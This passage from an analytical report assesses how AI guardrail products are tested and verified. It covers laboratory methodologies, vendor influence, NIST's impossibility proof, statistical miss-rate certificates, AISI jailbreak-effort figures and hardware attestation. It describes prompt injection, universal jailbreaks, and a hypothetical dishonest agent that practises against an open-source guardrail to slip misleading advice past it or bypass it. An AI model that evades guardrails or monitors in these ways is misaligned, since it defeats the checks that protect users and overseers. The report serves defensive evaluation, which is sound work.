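A compliant test can also leave out some vendors' results. In the MRG Effitas test, Trend Micro objected to the choice of product after the dispute phase and asked to be left out, and the laboratory agreed. AMTSO still confirmed the test as compliant, because its standard allows testers to offer an opt-out and requires them to honour it if they do. Trend Micro may have had a good reason to withdraw, but if vendors with poor scores tend to do so, the average score of those that remain will overstate how well products on the market perform.

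AMTSO's assessor reviewed the MRG Effitas test after it had finished, whereas SecureIQLab wrote the compliance statement in its plan itself, before testing. In NIST's terms, that statement is a first-party declaration. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists the guardrail test as TP193, but the signed statement gives TP158, probably through a copying error, so anyone who looks up that number will find SecureIQLab's cloud-firewall test.

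### NSS Labs' methodology

In April, NSS Labs (2026) announced a methodology that covers eight areas: prompt injection, data theft, resilience, policy enforcement, agents and their tool calls, logging, performance, and use with different models. Because agents are a separate area, its tests should give a defence buyer more information about them than SecureIQLab's single scenario does.

NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations. As with F5's score, the number of variations matters less than how many distinct attacks they come from. The laboratory will not give vendors "full visibility into test cases in advance", which makes it harder for them to prepare their products for the test, though this wording could still allow partial visibility. NSS Labs was firmer about a June test of a Zscaler network-security service, saying that vendors do not receive the specific attacks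 or techniques beforehand.

NSS Labs will test each product only on the features that its vendor publicly documents. This is fair to specialised products, since a prompt filter shouldn't lose marks for failing to control agents if it was never meant to. It also makes overall scores hard to compare. If one product scores 97% across all eight areas and another scores 97% across the four it documents, their overall scores are identical even though the first was tested on twice as many areas. A vendor with weak protection for agents could avoid being tested on it by leaving it out of the documentation, though the vendor then couldn't advertise that feature. NSS Labs says that it does not aim to declare a single winner and will show which capabilities each product supports, which buyers should check before they read any score.

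The Zscaler results suggest what a guardrail report might look like. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) gives the exact version, states that the settings were recommended or default, and reports that the service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples. The full report is free. The counts also let readers check the percentages. NSS Labs gives an exploit block rate of 99.05%, but its count of 311 out of 317 works out at 98.1%. Weighting may explain the difference, but the announcement doesn't describe any.

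### F5, AWS and Microsoft as collaborators

NSS Labs (2026) published two white papers on AI security six weeks before it released the methodology. It developed the papers with F5, AWS, Microsoft and other companies it did not name. The second paper gives buyers questions to ask when they shortlist guardrail vendors. F5, AWS and Microsoft all sell guardrails, so they helped write questions that buyers will ask them and their competitors.

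This could bias the results without anyone acting in bad faith. A company that has spent years on a product will tend to think the important tests are the ones its product does well on. The papers also argue that securing the model alone is not enough, which is probably true but is also the main reason to buy a guardrail.

In F5's *Setting the standard* (2026), the company's marketing director for AI defends working together on the grounds that the three companies see attacks, failed deployments and unusual cases that most vendors never encounter, and that buyers had no accepted standard for judging whether guardrails work. This is a fair argument, because a laboratory that worked without vendors would have to guess how customers install the products and could easily test the wrong thing. Competition among the three companies also makes it harder for any of them to add a criterion that favours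 its own product. Other vendors and customers could comment on the published methodology until 15 May.

Although the three compete, they all gain if tests make guardrails in general look good, or if the criteria suit large platforms better than small specialists. NSS Labs could ease this concern by publishing the comments it received and the changes it made in response. For example, the number of areas rose from seven in March to eight in April, and the April announcement does not explain why.

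The laboratory's lead partner, Keysight, is less of a concern. NSS Labs (2026) named the company, which makes test equipment, to help develop and run the programme. Keysight benefits from more testing regardless of which guardrail does best, although some of the vendors under test may be its customers.

On balance, the vendors' involvement in the white papers is not a reason to dismiss the methodology. Their involvement would be a much bigger problem if they had also chosen the attacks or set the pass marks, but nothing NSS Labs has published suggests that they did.

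### Results from web and cloud firewalls

The closest thing to a comparative guardrail test is SecureIQLab's 2026 test of 12 web-protection products, which included some attacks on language models. According to SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks*, nine of the 12 scored 100% on prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35%. F5, which announced its 100% score in August, therefore tied with eight other products. The test can help buyers rule out the weakest products but not choose among the top nine.

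When most products get full marks, the attacks were probably too easy to reveal differences between them. F5's web firewall scored only 19% in March, without AI Guardrails, and 100% in August, which suggests that these scores depend heavily on the set-up and the choice of attacks.

SecureIQLab leaves the language-model results out of its main security score, which averaged 86.80%. A product could therefore do badly on prompt injection and still get an excellent main score.

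The false-positive results separate the products better. SecureIQLab sent each product the same 1,452 harmless web requests. Four products blocked none of them, while the worst blocked 275, or 18.9%. F5's claim of "100% false positive avoidance" for its web firewall service probably rests on these requests. By the rule of three, a product with no mistakes in 1,452 requests has a false-positive rate below about 0.2% on traffic of that kind. SecureIQLab scored the 35 harmless language-model prompts separately, and they are too few to support such a low figure.

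SecureIQLab's cloud-firewall test is less directly relevant to guardrails, but its results should interest government buyers, who often rely on compliance evidence. Compliance and security scores are not good guides to each other. In the cloud-firewall test, products averaged 94.3% for compliance with policy requirements but 48.7% for defence against advanced evasion, which includes encrypted attacks and malware that keeps changing its code (SecureIQLab, 2026). In the web-protection test, compliance averaged only 63.95%, well below the main security score.

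Two sets of security scores from the cloud-firewall test are in circulation:

| | SecureIQLab's press release | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 98.5% | 99.07% |
| Lowest score | 36.3% | 44.81% |
| Average | 66.7% | 64.55% |
| Spread | 62 points | 54 points |

SecureIQLab's own page for its *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* gives the second average and spread. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reports the highest score, which is for its own product. The lowest score comes from a news aggregator's article, BriefGlance's *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds* (2026). The second set of figures is consistent, since 99.07 minus 44.81 is about 54.

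SecureIQLab notes that 12 vendors enrolled and 11 completed full testing, which may explain part of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because removing a product never raises the highest score. Either at least one score changed or one of the two sets contains an error. The compliance and evasion averages are the same in both versions. SecureIQLab does not appear to have published a correction. Laboratories can have good reasons to revise scores, but buyers who rely on those scores need a dated note of what changed and why.

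The firewall test also shows how a vendor's marketing can distort a careful result. Palo Alto Networks invites readers to measure their defences against "the 99% efficacy standard established" in the report, but the 99% is the company's own score. The next product in the top tier scored 79.52%.

### CrowdStrike v. NSS Labs and the right to test

A laboratory can publish a comparison only if it can obtain the products and use them as its tests require. In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in federal court in Delaware to stop it from publishing results for Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for protecting computers. CrowdStrike had paid NSS Labs for private testing, was dissatisfied with the laboratory's methods, and declined to join the public test. NSS Labs then got access to Falcon through a reseller. CrowdStrike argued that this broke its licence terms and misused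 its trade secrets.

The court refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released its results that month. When the two sides settled in 2019, NSS Labs conceded that its testing of Falcon was incomplete, that the product was not properly configured to block attacks, and that the results were inaccurate. This concession was part of a settlement, so it is not a neutral finding. If it was correct, though, the test CrowdStrike tried to suppress was flawed, and buyers had been reading an inaccurate score for two years.

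In 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, alleging that the vendors were using AMTSO's standard to shut out laboratories that would not follow it. It dropped that case in 2019 and closed in 2020. Vikram Phatak, its chief executive at the time of CrowdStrike's suit, runs the laboratory that now uses the NSS Labs name.

The dispute is relevant to both new programmes. Vendors who can veto tests will veto the ones they expect to lose, but if vendors have no say, a laboratory may install a product wrongly and publish the result. SecureIQLab has a sensible compromise, which lets vendors check the configuration and dispute their scores but gives them only limited grounds to withdraw.

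Licence terms still limit who can test a guardrail, and they kept commercial services out of Young's comparison. Some vendors may not restrict testing, and a court might not enforce such a clause. But a researcher without money for a legal dispute may not want to risk one, and a laboratory that buys a product without the vendor's cooperation takes a similar risk. Government buyers are in a stronger position because they can negotiate before they sign. A ministry could insist on the right to attack the product, bring in a laboratory of its choice and share the results with other agencies.

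## The NIST proof and the guarantees a guardrail can still offer

Every score discussed so far covers a finite set of inputs. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no guardrail can stop every attack, however many rules it has or however long it is tested. Apostol Vassilev, the senior NIST scientist who wrote the proof, said that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

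The proof is one scientist's result, not a NIST standard, and it doesn't bind agencies or vendors. Vassilev posted a preprint in December 2025, and the peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the article, Vassilev (2026), in May. The conclusion is probably true of any guardrail that lets people converse freely with a model, but the argument in the preprint doesn't establish it.

### Vassilev's definitions and proof

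*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from a policy that sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. A system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the unacceptable ones, and it is secure if attackers cannot make it stop doing so. The paper uses "guardrails" to mean every kind of control, from cleaning the training data to filtering at runtime.

He models these controls as a checker, C(T, p), which takes a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 only if T is true and p is a proof it can verify. In the first version of the theorem, prompts can be any length and the system has unlimited computing power.

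1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless question about the weather in front of it, tell the model to ignore that question, and so have a longer one.
2. Pick a number n and consider this statement about a prompt x: "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". The statement is false for a million zeros in a row, which a very short program can print. It tends to be true for long random strings, because a program has to contain more or less the whole string in order to print it.
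3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
4. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a search program that tries every unacceptable prompt with every possible proof, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and outputs that prompt.
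5. The search program is short. It consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the verified proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output.

This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts. Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

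### From the theorem to a jailbreak

The five steps closely follow mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 proof of a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev applies Chaitin's version correctly, but only to statements about the length of computer programs. A guardrail can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that prints it.

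Suppose an agency forbids any prompt that contains the word "bomb" and enforces this with a one-line filter. There are infinitely many such prompts, and all five steps of the proof apply to them. For some of them, nobody can prove that every program printing them is long. The filter blocks those too, because it only looks for the word. The theorem therefore holds for this policy even though no forbidden prompt gets past the filter.

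Real policies concern meaning, which a word filter ignores, but none of the five steps depends on meaning. The search program in step 4 has to go through all the unacceptable prompts up to a given length, so it needs a way to recognise them, and a program that could do that would be a perfect filter. The search could instead run through all possible strings, as Chaitin's does. The theorem would still hold, but the proof would then not use the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

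A filter that blocks everything is an even simpler counterexample to the broad claim, since it is finite and nobody can get past it. Vassilev's definition of alignment rules out such a filter by requiring the system to process acceptable prompts. However, his proof never uses that requirement, and NIST's summary omits it.

The claim needs the condition that the guardrail lets through nearly all legitimate requests in ordinary language. Requiring only that some prompts get through would also be too weak, because a terminal that accepts only 20 fixed questions about passport renewal, and gives a prepared answer to each, is useful and has no prompt that could jailbreak it.

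With that condition, one of Vassilev's examples is a better argument than the theorem. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be for history, academic cryptography or operational help with an attack. If a student and a thief type the same sentence, a filter that has only the text must treat them alike, so it either helps the thief or wrongly blocks the student. More rules won't change this, but information about the user might, and a defence ministry usually knows who its users are and what they are cleared to see.

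Computer scientists proved long ago that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something forbidden, such as delete a file. This limits guardrails for agents that run code. A guardrail can still avoid misses by refusing to run any code it cannot show to be harmless, but it will then refuse some harmless code too. Here too, the impossibility applies only to a guardrail that must never block anything legitimate.

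### Prompts of limited length

Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev has a second theorem for this finite setting, but its proof has a small flaw. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every unacceptable prompt, so the checker's failure to verify it does not show a limitation. A suitable choice of n avoids that case when the maximum length is large, as it is in current models.

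If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a table with the right decision for each would be a finite and perfect guardrail, at least where a right decision exists. Nobody could build that table, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Vassilev rightly says that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all. He also argues that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible attacks, but one rule can cover any number of prompts, as the word filter does. For real systems, then, the obstacle is a lack of resources to find and check a good filter, which Gödel's theorem doesn't address.

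The article presents Gödel's theorem as mathematics, but the theorem supports the article's conclusion only by analogy. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev compares guardrails to a finite set of axioms because one can always add more, but new gaps appear. The comparison helps explain how filters fail. The preprint's abstract mentions Gödel, but the published article's abstract does not.

NIST's practical advice is good even without the proof, because the adaptive tests that Fomin cites already support it. The announcement recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against what they find, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

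Although no seller of a general-purpose guardrail can credibly promise complete protection, a seller can still offer narrower guarantees that an outsider can check.

### A certificate for the miss rate

The most direct of these is a statistical certificate, which states with a chosen level of confidence that the miss rate is below a chosen limit. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce one for a guardrail in which a language model acts as judge. The researchers, who work at or with the IT consultancy Capgemini, leave the model unchanged and rewrite only its system prompt, the standing instructions that explain what to block.

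The certificate uses a formula from 1934, the Clopper–Pearson bound. If a guardrail misses k of m attacks, the upper limit U on its true miss rate is:

U = Beta⁻¹(1 − β; k + 1, m − k)

β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and Beta⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that any spreadsheet can calculate. U is the miss rate at which a guardrail would miss k or fewer attacks with probability β. With no misses and β at 5%, the formula gives almost the same answer as the rule of three.

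Suppose a ministry tests a guardrail on 300 attacks and it misses three, an observed miss rate of 1%. With β at 5%, U is about 2.6%, so the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than that.

The calculation is valid only if the ministry chose the configuration before the test. If it tried 20 configurations on the same attacks and kept the best one, the result may be due to luck. A standard correction divides β by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and three misses in 300, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 3.9%. A vendor that tunes its product on the test data and then quotes the uncorrected result overstates its evidence.

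Jawad and colleagues handle this in two ways. In the first, they generate 20 system prompts from one set of data, test them all on a second set with the correction, and choose the certified prompt that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. In the second, a language model rewrites the prompt over 20 rounds in response to the results, and a separate procedure limits how much information the model gets from the second set, so that the certificate stays valid. Neither method issues a certificate if no prompt qualifies.

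The first method failed to certify any prompt in four of 12 prompt-injection settings, and the second succeeded in all 12. The failures were partly due to small samples. One dataset had only 149 attacks for certification, and under the formula, a prompt could miss at most five of them to be certified as having a miss rate below 10%.

The table gives the second method's results on fresh test data, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. The hidden injections are instructions planted in documents.

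| Permitted miss rate | Hidden injections missed | Harmless documents blocked | Direct injections missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

All the certified prompts stayed within their limits. The researchers also repeated the experiment on hidden injections with 50 random divisions of the data at each of two limits, 20% and 30%. The method issued 99 certificates, and every test result was within the limit.

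These limits are very loose for defence use, and the confidence level was only 90%. Even so, the strictest certificate for hidden injections required blocking more than a fifth of the harmless documents. The certificate also covers only misses, because Jawad and colleagues measured wrongful blocks but did not set a limit on them.

The same test included Model Armor, a commercial guardrail from Google Cloud. It missed 94% of the hidden injections and 72% of the direct ones, and blocked 2% of harmless inputs in each dataset. The experiment's description omits Model Armor's settings, so the results may be a poor guide to how a well-configured installation performs. The test still shows that outsiders can measure a commercial guardrail's performance.

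### The assumption about future attacks

Like the confidence interval around F5's score, the certificate holds only for attacks drawn independently from the same distribution as those in the test. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it. A cloud provider's automatic updates could therefore void a certificate without the agency noticing.

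Attackers break the assumption deliberately. To test this, the researchers gave an attacker up to 100 differently worded versions of each of 30 hidden injections. Two guardrails whose prompts came from ordinary optimisation methods let through at least one version of about 80% of the injections. A guardrail certified at 10% did so for no more than 7%. This is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, and 7% is only two of the 30 injections. The certified guardrail, which used GPT-4o mini, also wrongly blocked 42% of harmless documents in the main test.

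The certificate is most useful against careless users and attackers who reuse known methods. It also suits secret work, because an agency can do the calculation itself. A ministry with a few hundred labelled prompts from its own classified work could certify a guardrail on them without showing them to a laboratory, and an outside statistician could check the procedure without reading them.

Buyers may hope to get a much lower limit by combining guardrails. If two products each miss 2% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.04%. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for layered safeguards, shows how quickly this advantage disappears when the products share a weakness. Let γ be the probability of a shared failure in which every layer may miss the attack, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the miss rates otherwise. The limit for the combination is then:

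γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂

With γ at 1% and both miss rates at 2%, the limit is 1.04%, about 26 times the 0.04% expected if misses were independent. Adding more layers cannot bring it below 1%. Products that rely on the same underlying model or training data are likely to share failures. An agency that buys two brands of guardrail may therefore get less extra protection than it is paying for, and it cannot detect this from each product's separate miss rate.

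### Checking answers against written rules

Formal verification offers certainty about a narrower question. AWS sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a model's answer is consistent with a written policy. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" and "mathematically rigorous guarantees" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the 99% figure in June in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

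The two claims are compatible, even though a proof has no accuracy rate, because the feature has two parts. A set of language models turns English into logical formulas, and these models can make mistakes. The other part applies logic to the formulas, and its conclusions follow from them with certainty.

For example, a staff policy might allow employees to take a career break if they have at least 12 months' service and their manager's approval. The customer uploads the policy, and a language model extracts a rule with variables for the months of service and the approval. A reviewer can compare this rule with the original. AWS also generates a report on how closely the rules match the source, and the customer can run tests before locking a version for use.

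An employee writes that she joined last spring and that her boss is fine with the idea, and the assistant answers that she is eligible. Before the rule can be applied, a language model has to determine whether "last spring" means at least 12 months ago and whether "fine with the idea" counts as approval. If it records 12 months and an approval, the answer follows from the rule and the feature returns "valid". If she actually joined 11 months ago, the proof is still logically correct, but it relies on the wrong length of service.

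AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* acknowledges that accuracy depends on how well the models translate the text, and that a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The feature might find the claim valid if no variable records whether the note is real.

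Checking only the final verdicts can miss bad translations. If the model records 15 months of service for somebody who has 20, the verdict is the same, and the error shows up only when it affects somebody near the limit. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on formal checks for AI agents, mentions research on detecting translation errors that don't change the verdict. An assessor should therefore test the rules and the translation separately, as AWS lets its customers do. A lawyer can review the rules, but testing the translation means measuring its error rate on a sample of real questions, which again assumes that future questions will resemble the sample.

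*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that ARC, a system with the same two-part design, exceeded 99% soundness, meaning that it almost never accepted an invalid statement. This is the right error to minimise, though a system can also achieve high soundness by accepting very little. At 99% accuracy, an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a month would still get about 100 wrong verdicts.

*Position* (2026) argues for combining a language model with a logic engine because the engine certifies every step it accepts. It argues that using another language model as the judge would give only a probabilistic guarantee. The distinction is sound, but the paper's main example is theorem proving, where the statement to prove is already in formal notation. An answer to a soldier's question about leave is in English, and translating it into formal notation makes the guarantee probabilistic again.

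Automated Reasoning checks also leave out most of what buyers expect from a guardrail. AWS warns that they don't protect against prompt injection or detect off-topic answers, and they work only in US English. They report findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to act on the result. A ministry could use them for travel expenses or procurement thresholds. They would be much less suitable for rules of engagement, where the hard question is often whether someone's behaviour shows hostile intent. If that question became a yes-or-no variable, the translator would still have to judge the person's intent to set its value.

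Formal checks may work better on agents' actions, which *LEANGUARD* addresses. A call to a payment system has separate fields for the amount and the recipient, so a checker can enforce a spending limit without interpreting any prose. Eslamimehr used a model-checking program to verify that, in a simplified model of the SAGE design, no component can disclose information externally without authorisation. If the real software matches the model, such proofs can guarantee that certain actions never happen, but they can't show whether a permitted payment was sensible.

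### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how much work a skilled attacker must do to defeat a safeguard, which neither certificates nor proofs cover. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and record how long it takes to find one. Of the three kinds of evidence, this is the closest to NIST's aim of making attacks require too many resources.

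The time needed to jailbreak some systems has risen sharply. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. But AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

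The results for 2026 are similar. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A foreign intelligence service could easily assign a specialist to such work for that long. AISI also developed universal jailbreaks for the successor, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before the launch, sometimes within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI said that it had fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

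How hard a model is to jailbreak can depend on the type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies' work on a narrow set of dangers. An agency that mainly wants to prevent leaks of its own documents may not benefit from that work.

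AISI's testers have better access than most attackers. They work with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements and can often test a system before its release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the testers tried to get GPT-5.5 to answer. An equally skilled outsider might therefore need longer than six hours, but there are many outsiders and only one of them has to succeed.

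The number of hours is also a much rougher measure than a miss rate. It comes from a small group of experts, and another group might have needed one hour or 30. It measures the time to the first success, after which an attacker can reuse or share the technique with little effort. The figure goes out of date when the developer makes a fix, and AISI could not confirm how well OpenAI's final changes to GPT-5.5 worked. Automation may make expert hours even less meaningful. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

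### Government testing of guardrail products

AISI tests the safeguards that AI developers build around their own models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these as "the safeguards employed by AI companies to prevent misuse", and AISI says it works with developers to improve them. The safeguards can include filters outside the model, so the tests are relevant to guardrails as a technique. But none of the posts listed on AISI's website, which date from February 2024 to October 2026, appears to be about a guardrail product that a vendor sells for use with other companies' models.

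AISI's closest work to this is a partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, which includes safeguard testing. Microsoft develops models and also sells guardrails to other organisations, so the work could in principle extend to those guardrails. AISI describes its purpose as strengthening the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

The US counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does not seem to have published a test of a third-party guardrail either. Its joint work with AISI has also been about models, most recently the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

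A government buyer therefore has no public figure for the effort needed to defeat F5 AI Guardrails or any of its competitors. AISI's figures for a model can't be used instead, because a guardrail in front of the model might add only a few minutes to an attacker's work, or it might add days.

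## Hardware attestation that a guardrail is running unaltered

A ministry could in principle check whether the guardrail on its servers is the copy it approved, even without an estimate of the effort needed to defeat it. This property, artefact integrity, is the sense of "verified integrity" closest to literal verification. The strongest way to check it is remote attestation, which researchers have recently applied to guardrails.

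### From source code to signed measurement

Verification begins with the build. If a developer publishes the source code and the build is reproducible, anyone who follows the instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical program. An outsider can then confirm that the program came from the code that reviewers read.

Next, the developer computes a hash of the program and of any model weights. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 256-bit hash, whatever the file's size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

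The developer then signs the hash with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. Two schemes, SLSA and in-toto, add signed records of how the developer built the file. But as *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out, these records don't cover what an agent does once it is running. They also can't show which file a remote server has loaded.

A trusted execution environment can. This is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change it. Intel, AMD and AWS all offer versions. While loading the guardrail, the environment hashes it, and engineers call the result a measurement. An outside verifier, which can be a small program run by an auditor, then takes these steps:

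1. It sends the environment a freshness value, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The hardware signs the measurement and the freshness value together and returns them.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware maker's published certificate.
4. It checks that the freshness value is the one it just sent. Otherwise the operator could replay a report from before a change to the software.
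5. It compares the measurement with the approved value.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so a report on the central processor alone would leave out much of the system. *PAL*M* (2026), a research design for attesting to properties of AI models, puts measurements of both kinds of processor into one signed report.

### Proof-of-guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this chain to a common situation in which someone offers an AI agent as an online service and says it has a guardrail, but users can't tell whether the guardrail is running. The researchers, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, placed an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program in AWS's protected environment. The hardware measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the developer's agent, which stays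 secret. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail.

The user receives a signed document containing the measurement m of the wrapper and a second hash:

d = Hash(x, r)

Here x is the user's input and r is the response. If m matches the published wrapper and d matches the conversation, the response passed through that guardrail code and nobody altered the response afterwards. In the researchers' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, however, d covered only the response, so an operator could in theory present a genuine "No" as the answer to a different question.

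The researchers tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document and the response itself. Verification caught all 210 attempts. Any correct implementation should do this, so the result mainly shows that the software has no obvious mistakes.

The delay was noticeable but tolerable for a chatbot:

| Step | Ordinary server | Protected environment | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
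| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The protected server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, at 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, but the total of about $140 a month would be a small expense for a ministry.

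The overhead was low partly because the wrapper called both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard through outside services. The measured code specifies which service to call, but the measurement doesn't cover what that service runs. If the service replaced Llama Guard with a weaker model, every check would still pass. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, makes the same distinction between attesting that certain code is running and attesting that a certain model produced an output. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside services, but here an outside service makes the guardrail's decisions.

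An agency could close this gap by running the models in protected hardware too. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured the slowdown for two models. At a fixed rate of requests, the wait for the first word of a reply rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity. Secure Boot, which checks software as a computer starts, was switched off on their test machine, so the study is evidence about speed but not about a secure installation.

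### A valid attestation and a harmful answer

Suppose an agency attests its guardrail in this way, and an employee asks for something harmful in unusual wording. The classifier rates both the question and the model's answer as safe, so the employee receives the harmful answer. An auditor who then checks the signed document still finds no problem, because the hardware's signature is valid, the measurement matches the approved value, and the hash matches the conversation.

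This would happen often with the guardrail that Jin and colleagues used. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. They state that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

Jin and colleagues also describe how a dishonest developer could exploit the method. The guardrail has to be open source for users to verify it, so the developer can practise against a private copy. A financial news agent could learn to word misleading advice so that the guardrail accepts it, and then show its users a valid proof. The hardware also doesn't measure the agent, so if the wrapper lets the agent run commands in the protected environment, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions, which would rule out some useful ones.

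### Attesting to an agent's actions

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends attestation from the guardrail's code to each action an agent takes. Before the agent has seen any outside document, a planning model reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order. A monitor then hashes each call the agent proposes and compares it with the next one on the list. If a web page contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger, the monitor blocks that call because it isn't on the list.

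The monitor also keeps a log in which every entry depends on the one before:

c_i = Hash(c_{i−1}, i, m_i)

In this formula, m_i is the hash of entry i and c_i is the running value after it. Deleting, changing or reordering an entry changes the final value, which the hardware signs. A regulator can therefore check the whole log with one signature. Signing took about 4 milliseconds, and the system added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the time added by using protected hardware.

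Comparing tool calls with the list blocked every injected call in the tests and allowed every expected one. The researchers used simulated tools, and an exact comparison can hardly give any other result. The comparison also blocks calls that result from a harmless change of plan.

Deciding whether an action complies with privacy law takes judgement, so KNOX uses a language model as the judge. The judge blocked every violation with two of the three agent models, and 81.8% with the third, Gemma 3 12B. In the remaining cases, the hardware would sign an accurate record of the judge approving a violation.

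### A changed policy file and a swapped model

Attestation is much better at catching changes. Suppose an administrator responds to complaints about wrongful blocks by editing the policy file to switch the guardrail to audit mode. If the hardware measures that file at start-up, the next measurement will differ from the approved value and the verifier will reject it. The mismatch doesn't show whether the change was a careless edit, sabotage or a legitimate update, so someone has to compare the files.

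If the guardrail fetches its policy after start-up, a change to that policy does not alter the measurement, so the verifier does not detect it. A buyer should therefore ask which files the measurement covers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes measuring the application, the model, the data and the agent's policy.

KNOX uses filters in the operating system to restrict what tools can do on the computer. In a test of 100 forbidden operations, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and adding the filters stopped them all. But the processor's report doesn't directly confirm that the filters were installed. Duddu and colleagues propose measuring the filters as well, but leave this to future work.

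The same method detects a swapped model if the environment hashes the weights as it loads them. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates this with agents that work across several organisations. Its monitor blocks an agent from starting if the agent's model, tools or standing instructions differ from the approved ones. However, the check runs in the same process as the software it guards and produces no signed hardware report, so an outsider would have to trust the operator's account of the result.

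### Attaching a test score to a version

Attestation could tie a test score, such as F5's 98.36%, to the exact version tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for AI models that should also work for a guardrail's classifier, which is itself a model.

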